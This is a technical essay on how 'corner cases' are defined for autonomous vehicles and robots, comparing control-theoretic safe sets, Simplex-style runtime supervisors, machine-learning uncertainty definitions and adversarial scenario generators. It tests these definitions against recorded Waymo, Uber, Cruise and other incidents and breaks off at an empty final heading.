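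Chou and colleagues look for the last states from which at least one controller could still guarantee safety, whereas the surface of Cao and colleagues' envelope marks the edge of a region that one simple controller can handle if the linear model is right. A machine on that surface may still be far from the point where an accident becomes unavoidable.

An ellipsoid also fits badly into a set with flat sides. The largest ellipse inside a rectangle touches the middle of each side and covers 79% of the area. For a box in four dimensions the share falls to 31%, and in six dimensions to 8%. The envelope always leaves out the corners of the box, where several quantities reach their limits together, which are corner cases in the older engineering sense. Cao and colleagues consider it an advantage that their samples avoid states that are physically impossible to control. A drone at its sideways limit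 that is still moving outwards at full speed is probably in such a state. But the ellipsoid can also exclude a drone at the same limit that is moving back towards the centre and may be easy to save.

A random start has zero probability of falling exactly on a surface, and a state with V = 0.98 is hardly safer than one with V = 1. In *Real-DRL*, a follow-up to the earlier paper, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) use a band of states instead. They multiply every limit of the safety set by a number η between 0 and 1, which gives a smaller set of the same shape. They call the states between the smaller set and the full one "marginally safe" and treat them as the corner cases. With η = 0.8, the band for the quadrotor's sideways error would run from 0.4 to 0.5 metres.

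The band solves the problem of thickness, but it is defined by closeness to the limits themselves. In the braking example, the limit is a gap of zero. A band near that limit would include a car creeping forward one metre from the obstacle, which can easily stop, but would miss the car 40 metres away on the wet road, which is certain to crash. Mao and colleagues therefore also require a backup controller that can bring the machine back from anywhere in the band without breaking a limit. Their definition is useful only where the engineer can build such a controller.

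### Testing, training and run-time supervision

A developer who knows the boundary can use it for both testing and training. For testing, it supplies hard starting states that the developer can rerun after every software update. If the new version fails from one of them, the failure was avoidable according to the model. For training, it supplies starting states that random sampling seldom reaches. Cao and colleagues therefore begin their training episodes on the surface of the envelope, which worked better than random starts in simulations of a quadrotor and of a cart balancing a pole.

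A supervisor can also use the boundary to protect the machine while it runs. At each step, Chou and colleagues' supervisor computes which actions keep the next state inside the controlled invariant set whatever the disturbance. If the controller proposes one of these actions, the supervisor lets it through. Otherwise, it replaces the proposed action with one of them.

In the braking example, suppose the supervisor checks the car once a second on the wet road. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 70 metres, the supervisor can let it coast until the next check, because 50 metres will remain, just enough to stop. At 60 metres, it must require braking of at least 1.9 metres per second squared. At 50 metres, it can permit only full braking. The set of permitted actions shrinks as the car approaches the boundary, where only one is left. A learned policy can be slightly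 wrong when many actions are acceptable, but at the boundary any error takes the car out of the safe set.

Control engineers call a related design the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex*, a 2026 paper on obstacle detection, credits the idea to Lui Sha, who co-authored the work on both the envelope and the band. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists the architecture's three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller and a monitor that selects which of them drives. According to Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor only has to check that a command will leave the system in a state that the simple controller can stabilise, not whether the command is correct.

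Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives the best performance over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers had known for more than 25 years. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in states that the secondary one could stabilise.

The relevant boundary for Simplex is therefore the edge of the region from which its backup can recover. This region is no larger than the maximal controlled invariant set, and it is smaller if the backup is not the best possible controller. A backup that brakes at only 3 metres per second squared on the wet road needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it has to take over 17 metres earlier than one that brakes fully.

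Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that overestimating the safe region is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the monitor switch away from the better controller too early. A single ellipsoid that has to hold under all conditions tends to be too small. For example, a car that always assumed a wet road would brake earlier than necessary on a dry one. Jäger and colleagues instead certify many smaller pieces in advance, which the machine combines at runtime into a region that fits its current conditions. On their path-following robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, and even the worst case was less than a tenth of the time between control commands.

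The monitor must also allow for delay. Cao and colleagues suggest Simplex as a backstop because training that starts on the boundary may destabilise their model-based controller. In their example, the monitor switches once the state has left the envelope. Mao and colleagues switch earlier, at the inner edge of their band, because sensing, computing and moving the actuators all take time. At 20 metres per second, the car travels five metres in a quarter-second delay, so a backup that needs 50 metres has to take over at 55.

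A supervisor can replace the controller or correct single actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls the first switching and the second shielding, and suggests shielding for local violations and switching when the assumptions behind the learned controller fail. Corrections matter in traffic because a crude backup causes problems of its own. In Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars, the only possible intervention was a full stop. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, report that this made the car overcautious even when the learned software had no fault. In their design, the safety layer first sends the learned layer the constraint its plan would break and requests a new plan. It takes over only if the new plan also fails the check. Their proof that the design is always safe assumes that the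 car starts in an invariant set and that the safety layer always has an action that keeps the car there.

Carmakers have adopted a similar division. NVIDIA says its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned end-to-end system to drive and a parallel classical safety system to keep the car within defined safety limits. NVIDIA does not call this design Simplex, and its description does not show that the limits form a controlled invariant set.

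All of these calculations assume an accurate estimate of the machine's state. In the braking example, the supervisor cannot check the gap to an obstacle that the perception software has missed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that if a pedestrian is missing from a car's model of the scene, reasoning from that model may be formally correct but not apply to the real scene. An unfamiliar object can therefore cause a crash from a state that the supervisor has wrongly classified as far from the boundary.

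Bansal and colleagues address part of this problem with a simple lidar detector that does not depend on learning. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least k·x + b, where the constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Obstacles farther away must be taller to be covered, so the guarantee also limits how fast the car may drive. If it covers an obstacle only within 50 metres, a car on the wet road must drive no faster than 20 metres per second to be sure of stopping, even if it brakes without delay. The guarantee covers only the existence of an obstacle, not what the obstacle is or what it will do next.

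## Corner cases as avoidable failures of a particular system

People who test vehicles usually start from a crash and ask whether a better driver could have avoided it. In the earlier example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second on a dry road, where it needs 25 metres to brake. A policy that reacts in half a second needs 35 metres in total, and one that takes a second needs 45. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the quicker policy stops with 5 metres to spare, while the slower one hits it at about 9 metres per second.

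| Gap | Reaction in 0.5 s | Reaction in 1 s | Instant full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 40 m | Stops | Crashes | Stops |
| 30 m | Crashes | Crashes | Stops |
| 20 m | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes |

The 40-metre gap is a corner case for the slower policy only. The 30-metre gap is one for both policies, because a car that braked at once would have stopped in time. At 20 metres no braking could have prevented the crash, so the crash is not evidence of a flaw in either policy. If the software had chosen to drive that fast towards an obstacle it could not yet see, that choice would be the mistake, and the tester would have to start the assessment early enough to include it.

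On this view, whether a situation is a corner case depends on which system is driving. A control theorist would put the critical gap at this speed at 25 metres whatever the software, but a tester would count gaps between 25 and 45 metres as corner cases for the slower policy and gaps between 25 and 35 metres for the quicker one. If an update halved the slower policy's reaction time, gaps above 35 metres would no longer be corner cases for it, even though the road and the brakes were the same.

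### Definitions based on the model and its task

Heidecker and colleagues (2024), in the journal *AI Perspectives & Advances*, sort earlier definitions of corner cases in machine learning into four groups:

- Erroneous behaviour: a corner case is whatever makes the model go wrong.
- Relevance: the case must matter for the task.
- Anomaly and novelty: the case differs from the data the model knows.
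- Information gain: a corner case is a sample that helps the model learn. It need not be rare, and may even be typical.

The groups overlap. For example, Bolte and colleagues' definition falls under both error and relevance because it requires an unpredictable object in a relevant place.

Heidecker and colleagues combine several of these ideas. For them, a corner case is relevant to the task, the model is very uncertain about it, and more data of the same kind should improve the model. Once any of these conditions fails, the corner case becomes a "common sample". Their example is a pedestrian detector that reacts to a person pictured in an advertisement on a car. If later training teaches the detector to ignore such pictures, the advertisement is no longer a corner case for it.

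They then turn the description into a formula. An input x is a corner case if

min over ŷ of ∫ w(x, y, c) · ℓ(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) dy > τ

Here ŷ is a possible prediction, y is the true answer, p(y | x) is the probability of that answer given the input, and ℓ is the loss for predicting ŷ when the answer is y. The weight w says how much the mistake matters in the context c, which can include the weather or the distance to an object. The threshold τ sets how large the weighted loss must be. The printed formula has "arg min", which would give the best prediction rather than its loss. A label such as "pedestrian" cannot exceed a threshold, so the intended quantity must be the minimum value, which is also what the paper's plots show.

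Suppose a dark shape on the road has a 10% chance of being a child and a 90% chance of being a shadow. A right answer has a loss of 0, and a wrong answer has a loss equal to the weight of that mistake. If the shape is far away and both mistakes have a weight of 1, the best answer is "shadow", with an expected loss of 0.1. If the shape is just ahead of the car and the developer gives a missed child a weight of 20, "shadow" has an expected loss of 20 × 0.1 = 2 and "child" has an expected loss of 0.9, so the minimum rises to 0.9. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, the shape is a corner case near the car but not far away, although the image is equally ambiguous in both places.

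Heidecker and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented data in which each point has two features and belongs to a red or a blue class. A classifier estimates how likely each point is to be red. Without weights, the loss is high where the two classes meet and also far from the centres of both. They say that many points where the classes meet are not corner cases, and that some relevant points elsewhere have too low a loss to stand out. They therefore define a weight function that is large in chosen parts of the plane, which makes the points they want stand out. Because the weights mostly determine which points stand out, the example shows that the formula can return points from regions a developer has already marked as important, but not how to find such regions among camera images.

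### Loss that more data cannot remove

The verbal description and the formula do not always pick out the same samples. The formula uses the loss of the best possible predictor, which is based on the true probabilities p(y | x). Any loss this predictor has comes from chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. Collecting more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and half of all pedestrians who look like this step out. Even the best predictor is wrong half the time, so the scene is a corner case under the formula with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.4. But if the network already predicts a 50% chance of stepping out, training on another million recordings of such pedestrians would not improve its prediction, so the scene does not fit the description.

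A loose horse in clear daylight is the opposite case. A network that has seen only ten horses may mistake it for background, and training on more pictures of horses would help, so the horse fits the description. But the image leaves no real doubt about what the animal is, so the best predictor has a loss of zero. The weighted loss is then also zero, whatever the weight, and can't exceed a positive threshold.

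Taken literally, the formula also does not depend on a particular model. The true probabilities and the best predictor are the same for every network, so a software update would not change the list of corner cases.

Developers do not know the true probabilities, so they must use the network's estimates. Heidecker and colleagues point out that a deployed system can compute the weighted loss this way without the correct answers. The horse then counts as a corner case if the network has low confidence in its prediction, but not if the network is confidently wrong. They therefore stress calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. They also warn that calibration is useless if the data change after deployment, and unfamiliar objects are one such change.

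A formula closer to the description would subtract the best predictor's weighted loss from the current model's and count a sample as a corner case if the difference is large. The difference is zero for the pedestrian and large for the horse. Developers cannot calculate it exactly, but they can estimate the epistemic part, for example by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. When discussing training, Heidecker and colleagues say that the samples of interest are relevant ones with high epistemic uncertainty, but their formula does not include that condition.

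### Who sets the weight

Heidecker and colleagues leave the weight to the developer of each application, but suggest basing it on an object's distance, its class or the complexity of the scene. Two companies with the same network could therefore have different corner cases. In the example of the dark shape, lowering the weight of a missed child from 20 to 4 reduces the minimum loss from 0.9 to 0.4, so the shape no longer counts as a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues present their data-based definition as free of manual specification. It avoids a hand-set weight but doesn't account for danger.

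A weight that is useful for choosing cases can do harm in training. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) analyses a network that estimates the probability of one of two classes, with errors on that class weighted 99 times as heavily as errors on the other. With the usual cross-entropy loss, if the true probability is q, the estimate that minimises the weighted loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

Weighting turns a true probability of 1% into 50%, 10% into 92%, and 50% into 99%. Training then gives the network little incentive to distinguish a 10% case from a 50% one, although the incentive to learn is stronger at extreme probabilities. On a pneumonia-detection task, training without the weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave a lower weighted loss than training with them. Developers can therefore use a weight to decide which scenes to collect without building it into the training loss.

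### Deciding whether a crash was avoidable

Testers who work from crashes don't need a weighted loss, but they need a way to tell avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses fixed rules to exclude crashes in which a pedestrian or vehicle suddenly appears inside the car's safety zone, and those in which another road user hits the car from the side or rear. These rules are easy to apply, but they could discard a rear-end crash that the car caused by braking for a shadow.

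Another test is whether a good human driver would have avoided the collision. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), which responds to a proposed United Nations regulation, uses simulations to estimate how likely a skilled and attentive driver is to avoid a collision. In the braking example, such a driver with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds needs 39 metres to stop. By this test, the crash from 40 metres is preventable but the crash from 30 metres is not, even though the brakes could have stopped the car in time.

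Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a physical test. They examine the last two seconds before each simulated collision and call it avoidable if, at any moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

The same search method found very different shares of avoidable crashes in different systems. With the simulator's built-in autopilot, 39.8% of the crashes were avoidable at a target speed of 60 mph and 80.3% at 48 mph. With a learned controller in the 60 mph set-up, the share was 84.1%.

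Some of the difference between speeds may come from the test itself. Two seconds before hitting a stationary obstacle, a car holding 60 mph is 54 metres away, but the formula requires 57 metres, so such a crash can never count as avoidable by braking. At 48 mph the car is 43 metres away and needs only 37. But the other vehicles in these simulations were moving, which changes the distances. At both speeds, about 31% of the crashes found by a rival search method were avoidable. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and regard the measure as only weak evidence that a developer could correct the fault.

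### The boundary band

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, search directly for avoidable failures. They distinguish the limit of what is physically possible from the limit of what the system under test can handle, and describe four regimes:

1. Ordinary traffic is far from both limits.
2. Physics-constrained scenes are aggressive but physically possible. They come from test generators that consider only the physical limit, and may reveal little about the software.
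3. Controller-bounded scenes lie near the limit of one system's ability. They come from generators that consider only that limit.
4. The boundary band contains scenes that a car could physically survive but in which the system under test fails.

In the braking example, the band for the slower policy runs from 25 to 45 metres. Traffic scenes have many more variables than one gap and one speed, so ScenePilot uses two scores to find the band.

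The physical-feasibility score, σ, uses the distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe driving, without the reaction time. It compares the space between two vehicles with the space they would need under maximum braking, both along and across the ego vehicle's direction of travel. It also allows for the sideways movement still possible before impact. Ruan and colleagues treat a scene as survivable if σ is zero or more, and a collision as unavoidable if σ is negative.

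The risk score, Φ, depends on the driving software. A small neural network learns from simulated runs to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the ego vehicle is to a collision. Apart from an extra term that speeds up learning, its training target is 1 at the moment of a collision and otherwise 0.95 times its estimate for the next frame. At ten frames per second, a collision that is certain to happen in one second scores 0.60, and one two seconds away scores 0.36.

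ScenePilot then trains a policy for the surrounding vehicles that raises Φ while keeping σ above a chosen margin. If σ falls below the margin, or is about to, that training step is used only to raise σ. The margin determines how far the search stays from the physical limit. The driving system collided less often with larger margins, in 37.6% of runs with margins up to 0.1, in 7.0% with margins between 0.3 and 0.35, and in none at 0.35.

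The "physical" limit depends partly on the chosen settings. Ruan and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared. At that limit, the car in the braking example would need 67 metres to stop instead of 25, so the score may exclude crashes that a real car could avoid. The score also leaves out reaction time, so it may include crashes that no real system could avoid, since even the best one needs a moment to sense and act.

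Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, also limit how hard a test may be. Their limit is the edge of the "largest feasible region", the set of states s for which V*(s) ≤ 0, where

V*(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s(t))

Here π is a driving policy, and h is −1 when every other vehicle is more than 10 centimetres away and 18 otherwise. A state is in the region if at least one policy could keep that distance at all times.

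The definition of this boundary does not depend on the controller, because the minimum covers all policies. However, Chen and colleagues estimate V* by training a network on 300,000 recorded interactions from only two driving agents, so the estimate may miss escapes that neither agent tried. Ruan and colleagues' objection that the boundary mixes the limits of physics with those of one driver therefore applies to the estimate. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated region was unstable when they changed the training settings, which they attribute to the limited data.

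ScenePilot searches for avoidable crashes, whereas FREA aims to keep the ego vehicle inside the feasible region and mostly produces near misses. At intersections in one simulated town, the driver under test collided in 5% of runs with FREA, compared with 37.5% when the attacking vehicles had no feasibility limit. Most of FREA's scenes are therefore corner cases in the control theorist's sense, but not failures of the driver under test.

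### A list that expires

If corner cases are one system's failures, the list of them becomes outdated with each software version. A developer might shorten the reaction time by letting the car brake on weaker evidence. The new version would stop from 40 metres, but it might also brake for shadows while a lorry is following closely. Rerunning the cases on the old list would not reveal this new failure. The length of the list is also a poor measure of progress, because it depends on how hard the tester searched as well as how well the car drives.

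Some failures carry over to other systems. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn scenes against the simulator's autopilot and replayed them with other driving software. The autopilot crashed in 11% of them, and one policy trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 88%. A scene found with one system can be useful for testing another, but the tester has to run it on the second system to know whether it is.

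Developers also have reason to keep scenes that their software now handles. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that when Waymo expands to new operating conditions, it builds the new test database starting from the scenarios for earlier ones. In the braking example, the 40-metre test would still be useful after the update, because a later version might again react more slowly.

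## Which definition fits the failures recorded on public roads

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA as a recall, even if the remedy is a software update. Recall reports that Waymo submitted between May 2025 and July 2026 cover four faults: hitting gates and chains, passing stopped school buses, driving into flooded lanes and entering closed freeway work zones. The reports span several versions of Waymo's software, and often document a fault from the first event to the fix and sometimes its return.

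Depending on how a corner case is defined, the failure reports should show scenes unlike the training data, cars with almost no room to avoid harm, or avoidable mistakes in situations that may be ordinary.

### Gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA sent a request for information that listed seven collisions between Waymo cars and chains or gates from December 2022 to April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the barrier or how it responded after detecting it.

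Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its evaluation. The main fix came in the software release of 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo says this release made such collisions much less likely, but gives no collision rates from before or after it. The collision of 11 December happened during the roll-out, and Waymo does not say which version that car was running. The formal recall of 1,212 vehicles followed in May 2025, more than four months after the last car received the update.

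Waymo's two explanations fit different definitions. A thin chain reflects little light back to a lidar, so a car that missed one may have been working from unfamiliar or poor sensor data. If the software detected the chain and the car drove on anyway, the error was avoidable. Gates and chains hardly move, so the cars probably had room to stop, although the report gives no speeds or distances.

### Stopped school buses

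Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from delaying public buses and school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that these existing features began to cause problems with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. A car would slow or stop for a school bus, but the software would then calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

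One such event, in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, reached the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

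Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that staying still for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

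The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by then. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer complained that five of them came after Waymo promised software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some cars did not receive the fix until 17 November, so these five violations don't establish that it failed.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an event in Austin on 12 January 2026. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. On a dry, clear morning, an empty Waymo car was travelling towards a school bus on a road with a 35 mph limit. It was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan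 about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

The November update changed what the software does once it has recognised an active school bus, but it could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. The two failures look the same to a bystander but have different causes. The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

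In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

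Knowing that most of the incidents came after the fix reveals little about whether it helped unless the total is also known. The update was finished about nine weeks after the wide release of the faulty software, and the query came about 50 weeks after that. If NHTSA had counted 100 incidents over the whole period, 60 of them after the fix, the weekly average would still have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. However, a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, so there may have been violations that were never cited.

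The autumn failures are good examples of avoidable error but poor examples of rare data or of states near a physical limit, because school buses are common on American roads and a car that has stopped for one has all the room it needs. The failures could still count as rare data if the unfamiliar input was inside the software. After the August release, the planning stage may have received predictions unlike those it had worked with before. Waymo's account is compatible with this, but then a search of the camera recordings for strange scenes would not have found the problem.

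### Flooded lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo describes this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop for such water. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio, and that the company then paused its service there in late April.

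On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could operate, but this first remedy did not change how they drive. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

The problem returned a month later, on 20 May, when an empty car drove onto a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had begun before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, one of the signals Waymo uses to restrict its cars.

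An AJC videographer, Rachael Knudsen, rode in a Waymo car during the same storm and got stuck three times. The car pulled over into a flooded church car park, later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then stopped in water under a bridge. Knudsen said that vehicles in the left lane under the bridge were getting through easily, but that her car took the right lane, where there was more water. She believed the car could not sense the water ahead. If she was right, the Atlanta failures included missed detections, whereas the car on 20 April had detected the flood.

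By November, at least one car had made the opposite mistake. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes during a San Francisco storm, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service the same day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Stopping was safer than driving into deep water, but it was still a poor choice if the next lane was clear.

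Deep water on a road is rare, which fits the data-based definition. But on 20 April the software had to both recognise the water and decide what to do without knowing its depth. At 40 mph (about 18 metres per second), a car braking at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 40 metres to stop. Waymo does not say how far away the car was when it detected the water, but the car had time to slow. By driving on, it moved from a state in which it could probably have stopped to one in which it might lose control.

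### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into closed work zones on freeways, one in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the signs closing the entry ramps and drove past them into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its operational awareness of closures.

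On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a neighbouring lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. The report, dated 2 July, mentions no further events, but it covers only a week of driving after service resumed.

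Work zones are common, but each has its own layout of signs and cones, so the cause could be either a missed sign or an unfamiliar layout. The other explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a reasonable aim (avoiding a hazard, not holding up a bus) overrode a more important one. This fits the older engineering meaning of a corner case, a combination of conditions that are each normal on their own.

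Seven cars making the same mistake in one day is also unlike human error. One driver may misread a line of cones that the next driver reads correctly, but cars running the same software can all fail there until somebody closes the route or changes the software.

### A child behind a parked car

A crash in Santa Monica, California, comes closest to the control theorist's definition. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was the normal drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

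Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would have covered about 3.2 metres while slowing to 6 mph and needed about another half metre to stop. At that point no ordinary driver could have done much better by braking.

However, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped in 2.8 metres from the same braking point and not touched the child. Whether the collision was avoidable therefore depends on when the assessment starts. The car was close to a physical limit once the child appeared, but an assessment that starts when the car enters a street full of children and parked vehicles also includes its choice of speed.

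### Other developers and earlier crashes

The same mixture appears outside Waymo's recent record. The crash that Cao and colleagues cite as the first caused by a Google self-driving car happened in Mountain View, California, in February 2016. Sandbags around a drain blocked part of the car's lane. The car moved around them at about 2 mph and touched the side of a city bus, because the software had predicted that the bus would yield. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles will yield less often. The sandbags were slightly unusual, but misjudging whether another driver will yield is an everyday error.

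In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact while travelling at about 44 mph, which puts it roughly 110 metres away. It needed about 24 metres to stop on a dry road. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The software kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it switched, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, which Uber later removed.

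Herzberg's crossing was unfamiliar to the software, which had no suitable category for her. Such crossings are not rare, and the car had ample room to brake. Better data might have helped, but so would a rule to slow down for any large object approaching the car's path, whatever its class.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but could not stop in time. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. The robotaxi's initial impact with her was close to the physical limit of what braking could prevent. The dragging was avoidable, because the car could have stayed where it was, but the collision that led to it was very rare. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such collisions.

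Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles after one of them hit a car in Las Vegas in April 2025. The software had predicted that a car coming out of a driveway would keep moving, but the car stopped, and the robotaxi had already steered towards it. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Poor visibility is the most likely of these causes to be a problem of unfamiliar or degraded data. Tesla's system also requires a human driver to supervise it, so in each crash the driver failed to intervene.

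In August 2025, a robotaxi operated by the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. The passenger was unhurt. Press reports alone do not show whether the software failed to detect the pit or detected it but misjudged a way around it.

For a comparison from outside road traffic, two Amazon delivery drones fell minutes apart during test flights in the rain in Oregon in December 2024. Their lidars gave false height readings, so the software registered the drones as landed and cut their motors in mid-air. Bloomberg reported that an earlier model had switches on its legs to detect contact with the ground, but the new model did not. The drones were flying normally, far from any physical limit, until the software shut off the motors.

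| Case | Unfamiliar input | Near a physical limit | Avoidable error in an ordinary situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, gates and chains | Possibly, if undetected | Unlikely | Yes, if detected |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | No, the cars slowed or stopped | No | Yes |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | Partly, the car asked for help | No, it had stopped | Yes, by a remote worker |
| Waymo, flood, 20 April 2026 | Rare, but detected | Not at first | Avoidable, but not ordinary |
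| Waymo, freeway work zones | Partly | No sign of it | Yes |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica | No | Yes, once the child appeared | Only if a lower speed was reasonable |
| Google, city bus, 2016 | Slightly | No | Yes |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, to the software | No | Yes |
| Cruise, first contact, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | Yes | No | Avoidable, but not ordinary |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | No | Only at the end | Yes |
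| Tesla, poor visibility | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo Go, Chongqing, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon drones, 2024 | Rain confused the sensor | No | Yes |

The avoidable-error definition fits more of these cases than the other two, but it is also the easiest to satisfy because it requires only that a better action was available. Developers might have anticipated the flood failures by searching for rare scenes, and the Santa Monica crash by calculating stopping distances. Neither method would have revealed the school-bus fault, which came from a software update. The earlier version had behaved differently in the same scenes.

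### How cases enter the record

These cases are not a random sample. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report. Austin's violations are unusually well documented, partly because of cameras like those on the school bus in the NTSB case, which photograph vehicles passing its stop arm. A car that makes an equally serious mistake on an empty road at night may leave no public record. A fault that one update or restriction can address is also more likely to lead to a recall than a set of unrelated mistakes with different causes.

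The explanations come largely from Waymo. In all four of its reports, the field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form is empty or marked as not reported. Waymo gives its explanation elsewhere in the form, in as much detail as it chooses. "Failing to recognize the construction zone" could mean a missed cone, a wrong map or a poor decision after correct detection, and each would have a different entry in the table. The NTSB's account of the January school-bus incident is more informative because it includes the question the car sent and the answer it received.

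### Whether most incidents are corner cases

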